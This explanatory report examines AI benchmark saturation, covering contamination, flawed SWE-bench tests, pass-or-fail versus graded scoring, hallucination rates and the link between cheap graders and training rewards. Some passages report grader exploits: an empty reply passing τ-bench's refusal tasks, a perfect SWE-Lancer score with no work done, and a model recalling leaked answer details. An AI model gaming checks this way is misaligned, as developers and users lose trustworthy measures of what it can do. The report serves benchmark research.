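| Language | 44 English only, 16 multilingual | English-only tests are more often saturated, but also older (48.9 months on average, against 32.9) |
| Who wrote the items | Experts, crowdworkers, programs or models | Expert-written tests are less saturated at similar ages, but the groups differ greatly in age |
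| Templates | 14 built from fixed patterns, 46 not | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |

They also fitted a statistical model that included these properties and the size of each test. Age and size had the most consistent effects, with older and smaller tests more saturated. The model fits the data closely, with an R² of 0.88, partly because the number of items is also an input to the index, S. With the earlier scores of 92% and 89%, S is 0.95 for a test of 100 items and 0.59 for a test of 10,000. The finding that larger tests are less saturated is therefore partly arithmetic, but using more items is still good advice because it reduces the role of luck.

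Age is a weaker predictor of saturation than the paper's discussion suggests. More than two in five of the newest benchmarks were already saturated, and the average index rises only from 0.51 in the youngest group to 0.60 in the oldest. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that greater exposure makes older benchmarks more saturated, because developers have had longer to optimise their models for them. But citations and appearances in company reports, which are rough measures of exposure, had no significant link to saturation after the researchers took age into account. Older benchmarks have also been used to test more generations of models, so one would expect age to have a modest effect if models had simply become better at the tasks.

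The result on private tests is the easiest to overinterpret because the study included only four private benchmarks. Each one accounts for 25 percentage points of the group's saturation rate, so the study could have detected only a very large difference between private and public tests. This makes the result weak evidence for Akhtar and Reuel's claim that the protection private test sets offer is a myth. Even if keeping questions private doesn't delay saturation, it makes leaked answers a much less likely explanation when models tie.

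Expert authorship is the only design choice with some evidence that it helps a benchmark resist saturation. Crowdsourced tests are more saturated partly because they are older on average, but expert-written tests were still less saturated when the researchers compared tests of similar age. This may be only because experts write harder questions, and the statistical model didn't include difficulty. The advantage also doesn't last indefinitely. The paper lists ARC-AGI among the expert-written tests that had held up for years, but even its third version is now saturated.

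### Why scores converge

The index can show that models have tied but not why, and the cause determines what a benchmark's makers can do about it.

Sometimes the models have mastered the task. Researchers once used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to test new techniques. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) report in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that the best methods now classify about 99.87% of the images correctly and that researchers consider MNIST essentially solved. Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation of this kind as a success, and it calls for a harder task rather than repairs to the benchmark.

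New problems are a good test of whether a model has really mastered a subject. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes how the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human contestants' solutions. The contest uses new problems every year, so a high score there is much better evidence of mathematical ability than the same score on an old set of questions.

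Contamination can also produce high scores when models haven't mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues cite Balloccu and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. Leading models can all approach 100% if they have all seen the answers, but if only some have, the leak creates a gap in scores that doesn't reflect ability.

Checking for leaks is laborious even with full access to the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, which makes about five million possible pairs. It looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning in different words. Outsiders can't run this check on a commercial model because they don't have its training data.

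A model can also learn the form of a test without having seen any of its questions. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, and versions of it that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. In the published results, these versions scored an average of 27 percentage points higher than the original.

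Wang and Heckel then gave every model the same preparation. Each model first practised on a single solved problem to learn what kind of answer the test required. Next, it attempted the benchmark's questions repeatedly and was rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer, so this stage didn't use the answer key. Afterwards, the average gap had almost vanished. The original model could apparently already do much of the mathematics but wasn't used to the task.

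The preparation may also have taught the original model some mathematics. Models did about equally well on questions that Wang and Heckel had kept out of the preparation, so they probably hadn't just adapted to particular questions, but this doesn't show whether they had gained skill. One version, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept its lead, so not all further training is just familiarisation.

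In this experiment, the tied scores reflected the models' relative ability more accurately than the earlier gap did. Something similar may happen on popular benchmarks, where developers have commercial reasons to prepare their models for the test. Once every developer has done so, the models may score about the same because they are about equally good, while their scores may overstate how well they would do on an unfamiliar task.

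Such preparation can begin in the first stage of training. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers trained over 500 models and chose training documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. The best existing methods of choosing data would have needed 1.8 to 2.8 times as much computing to do as well. The researchers suggest that aiming at a varied set of benchmarks builds broadly useful abilities, so higher scores can reflect real improvement. Developers know how to raise the score on a test once it exists. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive but has a "much clearer playbook" than creating meaningful tests for the strongest models.

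Errors in the answer key cause ties by lowering the score that a model can reach with correct answers. If 5% of a test's answers are wrong, every model that always gives the right answer scores about 95%, and a model that scores 99% must have matched some of the mistakes. Ott and colleagues note that even the best possible model may be unable to get a perfect score on such a test. Faulty grading programs have the same effect, as when tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct code. A benchmark's makers can fix these faults, but until they do, a plateau at 95% looks like a limit of the models.

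Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality issues, including contamination and wrong answers, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. Those 40 were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also about 21 months older on average. The issues may have caused the saturation, or researchers may have had more time to find issues in older benchmarks.

The last cause is too few items. AIME 2025, a mathematics contest that developers use as a benchmark, has 30 questions. If two models score around 90%, the textbook formula requires a gap of about 15 percentage points, or four to five questions, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. On MMLU, which has roughly 14,000 questions, a gap of 0.7 points would be enough. The required gap shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many. That is practical for multiple-choice questions but much less so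 for tasks that take an expert days to write and check. Scoring each item as pass or fail discards further information, which makes it even harder for a small test to separate models.

### Why a ranking can outlast its scores

A benchmark with inaccurate scores may still rank models correctly. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes this argument in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Hardt accepts most of the criticism of benchmarks and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Under statistical theory, test data should be kept hidden, but researchers put it online and competed on it for years. By that theory, the scores should have become meaningless, yet the field made real progress by following them.

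Hardt's explanation is that models tend to keep their ranking from one dataset to another even though their scores change. Well-known models rank in largely the same order on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, which consists of tiny pictures of ten kinds of things, such as frogs and trucks. In a stricter test, researchers used noisy web data to build ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. They then trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

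In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo, a co-author of the saturation study, describes a similar result from 2019. Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet in the same way as the old ones. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but their ranking barely changed. Years of competition on the old images had evidently not favoured some models much over others. Koyejo concludes that a benchmark can work as a compass, showing developers which of two designs is better, without certifying that either is good enough to use.

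Evidence is mixed on whether rewording a benchmark's questions changes how language models rank. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that rewording the questions of six benchmarks left rankings largely intact, though the original scores may overstate what models can do. But *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) reports a test of seven small models on eight tasks in which performance shifted by 10 to 50 percentage points between natural phrasings, enough to distort a leaderboard. Small models may be unusually sensitive to wording, so this result may not apply to the strongest models.

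Hardt doubts that the stable model rankings of the ImageNet era extend to language models. ImageNet-era models all learned from the same training images, whereas today's developers choose their own data, so a worse model can rank higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same relevant material before testing it. Wang and Heckel's results support this. Two tests of mathematical word problems, GSM8K and MathQA, ranked the same models very differently before this training and much more consistently after it. But outsiders can rarely train the leading commercial models in the way the method requires.

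Hardt compares combining many tasks into one ranking to holding an election in which each task casts a vote, and every method of counting such votes has flaws. On popular combined benchmarks, adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order at the top. The mix of questions also affects the ranking. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) drew 1,000-question tests from a shared pool in four different ways, and repeated this 100 times. When the mix changed, the overall order could stay roughly the same, but some pairs of models swapped places, and the model that a user would have picked as best changed.

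Model rankings can be less stable in the middle than at the top and bottom. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models by how often they gave unsafe answers, using several benchmarks and scoring methods. The clear outliers mostly kept their places, but one mid-ranked finance model moved by as many as nine places. The researchers left one scoring method out of this comparison because its scores were so close to the maximum that they barely separated the models.

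This limits how far Hardt's argument can defend a saturated benchmark. The image studies compared models that spanned years of progress. Across a range that wide, two rankings can agree almost perfectly even if luck determines the order of the top few models. Akhtar and colleagues studied only the top few. Math-500 can still show that a 2025 model is far better at mathematics than GPT-2, which scored 6.9%. But the top two models, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, scored 99.2% and 99.0%, a difference of one question.

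## How pass-or-fail scoring hides differences that remain

Two models can tie on a benchmark even when one did better work. Most agent benchmarks score each attempt as a pass or a fail by checking it against an answer key, such as a set of tests or an expected end state. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks and argue that pass-or-fail scoring causes much of the apparent saturation.

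A few hundred pass-or-fail results are too coarse to show small gaps between the leading agents, especially when the tests misgrade some attempts. Pass-or-fail scoring also gives an attempt that is far better than the reference solution the same score as one that only just matches it.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent doesn't see the tests used to score its code change (called a patch). Some tests check the repair itself, and others check that everything else still works.

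In September 2024 the top ten agents on the leaderboard spanned 19.2 percentage points, and two years later they spanned 3.6. Dong and colleagues sorted the agents into tiers by going down the ranking and starting a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the current tier's leader. The top ten formed three tiers in 2024 and form one now. The single tier is a borderline result, since 59% of random redraws of the tasks gave two tiers, but no pair among the ten differs reliably. The largest gap between neighbours is 1.4 points, or seven tasks, and the method reliably detects only gaps of about 6.3 points or more.

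A set of 500 tasks gives little information about how the top agents differ, because they mostly solve the same ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Have Converged* that the top ten agents all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51. Only the other 164 tasks distinguish between any of the ten, and the top two differ on just 36.

The leaderboard is an even poorer guide to which model is best, because each entry combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and controls its steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points. That range is eight times the spread of the top ten, though the scaffold may not explain all of it, because different teams made the entries at different times.

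The hidden tests also pass some incorrect patches. One task concerns how Django, a toolkit for building websites, passes a password to a database program that accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so it passed 25 patches that fail when the password is stored as a number. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to write subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then to write further tests that caught them. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved the agent to fifth place.

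That drop is weaker evidence about the agent than it seems. Dong and colleagues found that the stricter tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches and reverse the order of eight neighbouring pairs in the top 30. Deleting the same share of passes at random reverses about as many. The stricter tests do narrow the leading group from 23 agents to five, but they don't establish an order within it. Some rejected patches may also be correct, since language models wrote the stricter tests and voted on which patches were wrong.

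Other tests reject correct code. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review an earlier set of problems, and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 tries. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests require details that the task never mentions. In one case they require a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. Others check for extra features. For example, one task describes a single bug, but its tests cover three.

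The 59.4% rate of flawed tasks applies only to problems OpenAI picked because models found them hard, but it still amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. An agent that solved all the others would score about 84%, so the leaders, at up to 79%, are closer to the practical ceiling than they appear. The top ten together solve 91% of the tasks, so at least one of them must have passed some of the flawed ones.

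Contamination can help an agent do that. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. Models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce details of some official fixes. Skill alone won't reveal an unstated requirement, so a flawed test can reward a model for having seen the answer.

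OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. In one task described in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two. Yu and colleagues had already found that the tests on SWE-bench Pro, despite its harder tasks, needed strengthening about as often as those on SWE-bench Verified.

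### What a pass mark hides on ALE-Bench

The cap matters most on tasks where a solution can keep getting better. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) has 40 such tasks, taken from contests on the Japanese programming site AtCoder that lasted four hours to about two weeks. Each contest sets an optimisation problem, and entrants compete for the best score instead of looking for one correct answer.

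The top ten models on ALE-Bench form three tiers by contest score. Dong and colleagues re-scored the same runs as passes or fails, with the median human contestant as the pass mark. Five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten became a single tier. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, but their margins did not count toward the pass-or-fail score.

Partial credit for runs below the median human didn't separate the top ten. Keeping pass or fail below that level and giving credit only for the margin above it restored all three tiers, so the hidden differences were in how far runs beat the median human. With only 40 problems, the exact number of tiers is uncertain, but the top ten still split into at least two in 99.6% of random redraws. ALE-Bench has never officially used pass-or-fail scoring, so the experiment shows what such scoring would have hidden.

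The usual response to saturation is to make the test harder. In one experiment, raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score split the top ten models released after 2025 into two tiers, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 then scored zero on every problem. A pass mark tuned to separate those earlier models left the later top ten tied. Each pass mark separated models only within a narrow range of ability. The experiment didn't simulate the new tasks that a real new version of a benchmark would usually include.

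### A score with room above the reference

Suppose the task is to make a program faster. Dong and colleagues fix two points on the scale, a baseline (such as the original runtime) and a strong reference (such as the runtime an expert achieved). They then derive a score from two requirements.

The first is that units shouldn't matter, so measuring in seconds or milliseconds gives the same score. The score can then depend only on the ratio x = J / J_base, where J is the measured quantity and J_base is its baseline value.

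The second is that successive improvements should add up. Doubling a program's speed and then tripling it makes it six times as fast, so the credit for a factor of six should equal the credit for two plus the credit for three. In general, f(xy) = f(x) + f(y). The only continuous functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm, f(x) = k log x. Choosing k so that the reference, J_ref, scores exactly 1 gives:

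s = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 3 count as 3. An attempt that fails a basic correctness check also gets 0, however fast it is. The benchmark's overall score is the average over its tasks.

If the baseline takes 100 seconds and the reference takes 25, the reference is four times as fast as the baseline. A 5-second run is 20 times as fast as the baseline, so it scores log 20 / log 4, or about 2.2. Pass-or-fail scoring with the reference as the pass mark would record this run only as a pass.

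| Runtime | Pass or fail | Log-ratio score |
|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | Fail | 0 |
| 50 seconds | Fail | 0.5 |
| 26 seconds | Fail | 0.97 |
| 25 seconds | Pass | 1 |
| 5 seconds | Pass | 2.2 |
| 1 second | Pass | 3 (3.3 without the limit) |

The upper limit of 3 stops a single task from dominating the average. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark in which agents speed up existing software, includes a task where the expert made the code only 1.001 times as fast. Without the limit, an agent that doubled the speed on that task would score nearly 700. The choice of 3 is a convention, but the tiers on ALE-Bench stayed the same with a limit of 2 or no limit.

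The second requirement is a choice about what to value. It means that cutting a runtime from 100 seconds to 50 gets the same score as cutting it from 10 to 5, although the first saves ten times as many seconds. Someone waiting for the result might prefer a linear score, which counts the seconds saved. But linear scores can depend heavily on a few tasks. On ALE-Bench, the top 5% of tasks contributed 79% of the linear total, compared with 11% for the log ratio.

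### Where graded credit doesn't help

Dong and colleagues applied the same comparison to other benchmarks that publish a measured quantity for each run. In AlgoTune, agents speed up numerical programs, and in MLE-bench, they enter machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The team used a linear version of the score for MLE-bench because many Kaggle measures have no natural zero.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers in the top ten, pass or fail | Tiers in the top ten, graded |
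|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (seven models) | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |

On MLE-bench, pass-or-fail scoring already separated the leaders, and a few extreme results made the graded ranking less clear. On SWE-fficiency, partial credit up to the expert's level worked best, producing five tiers. The benchmark's official score is also continuous, but it produces only one tier because failed tasks dominate the kind of average it uses. A continuous score can therefore rank badly if the benchmark combines the tasks badly. The evidence for giving extra credit for beating the reference comes mostly from ALE-Bench, with weak support from AlgoTune.

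Many tasks don't produce a quantity to grade. For example, an agent asked to delete Amazon's cookies either deletes them or doesn't. The researchers found that the tests for 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which agents carry out at a command line, compare a quantity with a threshold. They found no such tasks among 30 from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld and 20 from τ²-bench, another agent benchmark. Samples this small could miss such tasks even if they made up 10% to 15% of a benchmark, but graded credit clearly can't fix most of these benchmarks unless their makers rewrite the tasks.

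Pass-or-fail tests often take a measurement and then discard it. One Terminal-Bench task, for example, is to speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query but records only whether it beats a threshold. The researchers reran 13 tasks of this kind with the tests changed to print the measurement. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro had tied under pass-or-fail scoring. On a task about investment portfolios, all of their runs passed, but Claude Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9-fold, compared with 1.3-fold for the other two models, which was about the same as the reference solution.

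This rerun is better evidence about single tasks than about which model is best overall. Each model had three tries per task, and the quantities narrowly separated only one of the tied pairs. Differences were clearer in the amount of text processed, which was recorded for six of the ten agents tied at the top of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Their medians differed by up to a factor of 7.3.

### CORE-Bench after its scores reached the ceiling

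Even a task with a single correct answer can provide information beyond whether an agent got it right. CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code and data behind a scientific paper and asks it to reproduce specific results. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) kept using the benchmark after its scores had reached the ceiling and studied six things besides accuracy.

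The researchers first checked whether the benchmark was valid. By reading the agents' logs, they found 15 errors in tasks and 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as copying a result that was already in the files. Weaker agents hadn't got far enough to expose many of these problems. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, the top agent scored 100% and the next four tied at 97.4%, each missing one task, so the high scores hadn't depended on the faults. The researchers then tested whether the agents' skill carried over to other fields. On 19 new tasks, mostly in engineering and physics, the leading agents again tied near the maximum score.

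The agents did differ in efficiency. GPT-5.3-Codex and a version of GPT-5.4 both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less to run. In a test of reliability, five agents ran five more times and reported their confidence in each answer. They succeeded 93% of the time, with an average confidence of 32.1%. Their confidence fell when their commands produced error messages, but it didn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so it would be little help in deciding which results a person should check.

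The fifth comparison paired models with different scaffolds. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI, but 51.3% with CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 got its perfect score with CORE-Agent, so a scaffold that suits one model can greatly lower another's score. A single score can't show this, and even equal scores can come from solving different tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

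The last study was an uplift trial, which compares people working with AI to people working without it. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, using an agent in half of their 50 sessions. Working alone took them 2.11 times as long. That probably understates the benefit, because five of the 25 sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with an agent did. But the trial had few participants, who also ran it, and they had no verified results to check either set of reproductions against.

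These measurements need repeated runs, full logs and, for the trial, many hours of human work. Harder tests are still needed too, because developers can't use CORE-Bench to find out which agent can do more difficult reproductions.

### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

On an ordinary question-and-answer test, a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from Artificial Analysis that separates the two. The original version has 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and engineering. The prompt tells the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than being wrong. One question asks for the energy content of a coal product, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partly correct and 28.0 as incorrect.

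The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get fully right, including those it declined. It measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a November rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

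Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 were one point apart in the firm's overall ranking in October. Out of 100 questions on this test, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 58 correctly and 5 incorrectly. Claude Opus 5.5's published scores imply that it answered about 65 correctly and 17 incorrectly. Counting only correct answers would put Claude Opus 5.5 ahead, but someone who didn't check the answers would accept more than three times as many wrong ones from it as from Gemini 4 Carbon.

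The rate can mislead if read alone. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0% and be useless. The rate also excludes questions a model got right, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% doesn't mean that most of its answers were wrong. Its accuracy was the second highest of any model. Models can't search the web during the test, though searching could prevent some guesses in everyday use.

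### From passing tests to released software

Even a better score for each task would leave out what happens after the tests pass, when people review and release the software and users decide whether they want it.

AI has increased output at the early stages of this process much more than at the later ones. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. Developers who used every generation of tools, up to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (sets of saved changes to code) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

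Developers launched more new apps across four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, and a count of releases doesn't measure whether each release became larger.

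Coding benchmarks may still measure coding accurately despite these results. If human review is the bottleneck, a model could deserve a perfect score and still raise releases only modestly. Some benchmarks have begun to test more of the process. According to Artificial Analysis, FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether the person in charge of a project would accept the agent's change. It still doesn't measure whether the change is released or used.

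In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests. Output per developer had nearly doubled by the tenth month. After adjusting for changes that affected everyone, the researchers attribute an increase of about 50% to AI, but the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use the tools.

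The extra changes were larger than before, and more of them added features or fixed bugs, so developers hadn't met the target by splitting up their work. But each reviewer now handled about twice as many changes, automated tools reviewed more changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence that quality held up, although this measure misses mistakes the company didn't notice.

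## Why tasks with cheap automatic checking get most of the benchmarks

Benchmark makers mostly pick tasks that a program can grade instead of a person. Tests can check a code change in seconds or minutes, for example, while a colleague may need an hour to read it. In many of these tasks, checking an answer is also far easier than producing one. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this difference the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Solving a sudoku means trying many numbers, but checking a finished grid is trivial.

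Other tasks are no easier to check than to do. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Proposing a diet of only bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

Preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer to a competition math problem may be hard to verify from scratch, but with an answer key the check is immediate. Good test cases do the same for code. Someone still has to solve the problem or write the tests first, but only once.

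### What makes a task checkable

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked by quality. Wei observes that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that most lack the fifth.

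The table applies the first four to different kinds of work, including proving a theorem in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

| Property | Fixing a software bug | Proving a theorem in Lean | Drafting a contract | Advising on strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed truth | Mostly, if the required behaviour is clear | Yes, once the statement is fixed | Lawyers agree on many errors but less on the best draft | Often none, even among experts |
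| Speed | Seconds to minutes | Usually seconds to minutes | Hours of a lawyer's time | Months or years until results appear |
| Scale | Thousands of attempts at once | Thousands of attempts at once | As many as the available lawyers can read | Very few, since a company can follow only one strategy at a time |
| Low noise | Good if the tests are thorough | Very good | Moderate, because reviewers differ | Poor, because luck and competitors affect the result |

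Contract drafting can be partly checked by a program. The program can confirm that a contract names both parties and a governing law, but it can't easily check whether a clause will protect the client in a dispute nobody has foreseen. A benchmark maker who wants an automatic grader will therefore tend to test the first kind of requirement and leave out the second.

Even expert graders make noisy judgements. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A benchmark with graders like these would need many repeated judgements to tell two similar models apart.

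### What a checker costs

Automatic checking takes little effort only after someone has built the checker. For OSWorld, the desktop benchmark with the cookie-deletion task, Xie and colleagues spent about one hour per task preparing the starting state and about two hours writing and examining the grading script. Some scripts required reverse engineering, for example to decrypt account information in an email program. The whole benchmark took about 1,800 hours of work, or almost five hours per task.

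Computer science students completed OSWorld's tasks in a median of 112 seconds, so writing a grader took about 64 times as long as doing the task. OSWorld therefore lacks Wei's asymmetry in the usual sense, but each grader takes almost no effort to run once it is written. If a person needed two minutes to check an attempt by hand, a script that took two hours to write would start saving time after 60 attempts. A popular leaderboard can collect more than 60 attempts at a task, and training a model can require far more.

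Some fields produce automatic checkers as part of their ordinary work. Software developers write tests to protect their own code, and SWE-bench reuses those tests. Lawyers and managers don't normally write programs that can check whether a new contract or plan is any good. Part of software's advantage therefore comes from how developers already worked, not from the nature of software.

Language models may make new checkers easier to build. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) had a coding agent write graders without seeing a reference solution or any of the attempts to be graded. The paper then compared their verdicts with those of the official graders, excluding tasks and attempts on which the official verdict was unreliable. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.79 on customer-service tasks and 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, but only 0.47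 on Terminal-Bench.

The system also needed rules that aren't stated in the tasks. For instance, a customer-service agent must get the customer's confirmation before issuing a refund, but that rule is in the company's policy, not in the request. Zhang and colleagues gave the agent a library of 19,603 such rules, of which 18,828 concern finance or law. That suggests a grader in those fields would have to know a great deal. None of the six benchmarks in the study tests legal work, so the results don't show whether the library is enough to grade it.

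### How often automatic graders are wrong

A checker that is cheap to run can still be wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in how they checked the outcome, and seven had flaws in the tasks themselves, such as shortcuts or tasks that were impossible to complete.

One of the ten was τ-bench, in which agents handle customers' requests. Some requests to its simulated airline are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the agent is supposed to refuse them. An agent that replied with nothing also passed those tasks. It scored 38%, more than an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o. On SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, an agent could score 100% without completing any tasks.

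KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Its grader ran each program on random inputs and compared the output with that of a correct program. This catches a mistake only if the inputs expose it. For example, if a program should turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged, but every test input is negative, a program that always returns zero will pass.

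Zhu and colleagues chose their ten benchmarks mainly for popularity and variety, so the seven-in-ten figure isn't an estimate for all agent benchmarks. Some benchmark developers have since repaired their graders. But popular benchmarks get the most scrutiny, and there is little reason to think obscure ones are better.

Automatic graders also fail runs that should have passed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Dong and colleagues report that about one in six failures on OSWorld was wrong. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of physics research, reports nine wrongly failed runs among 168, or about 5%. The specialists who had written the tasks found these errors by reading the agents' logs and output files, and other reviewers then repeated the check. Such audits require some of the expert labour that an automatic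 grader saves.

These errors weaken the case for automatic grading, but it is still cheaper than human grading. A benchmark maker can fix a faulty script once and rerun it on every earlier attempt, but has to pay someone to reread the work if a human grader applied an inconsistent standard.

### From grader to training reward

The program that scores a benchmark can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Suppose it tries one programming task 16 times and four attempts pass the tests. The training method then changes the model so that the steps in those four attempts become more likely. This requires only a score for each attempt, which a benchmark's grader already produces, so no person has to read the attempts.

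Wei argues that being able to verify solutions is equivalent to being able to build a training environment. He derives "verifier's law" from this, that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He generalises from the history of the field and doesn't measure the effect. The mechanism is sound, though, because a fast and accurate checker lets a developer run many more rounds of training.

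This can start a loop:

1. Researchers build a benchmark around a task with a cheap checker.
2. Developers use that checker, or one like it, to reward models during training.
3. Models improve quickly at the task, and the best ones reach the top of the benchmark.
4. Researchers write harder tasks of the same kind, often reusing the software and the grading method.

Training also creates demand for harder tasks. If all 16 attempts at a task pass, a method that learns from differences between their scores learns nothing from that task. Developers and benchmark makers therefore both want harder problems with the same kind of checker. A subject with an automatic checker can keep gaining benchmarks even as the best models saturate them, while a subject without one gets few benchmarks and little training of this kind.

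This turnover is visible in model cards, the documents in which developers report a new model's test results. Dong and colleagues examined 57 cards and found that only about a third of the agent results in a card could be compared with those of the same company's previous flagship model. For the rest, the benchmark, its version or the test conditions had changed. Saturation causes only some of this turnover, since contamination and other problems also contribute.

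Some benchmarks are used to improve AI systems as well as to test them. Xie and colleagues designed OSWorld's environment for both learning and evaluation, and many copies of it can run at once. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a research system in which coding agents modify their own code. As Kirgis and colleagues describe, it keeps new versions based on their scores on SWE-bench and another programming benchmark. Zhang and colleagues report that other self-improving agents have raised their scores on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench in a similar way.

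These systems mostly change the software around a model rather than the model itself. They show that a benchmark's grader can drive improvement, but not how often companies train their leading models on public benchmarks. A company can also write its own programming tasks instead of using SWE-bench. Automatic checking would then still speed up both training and benchmark building, even if neither directly contributed to the other.

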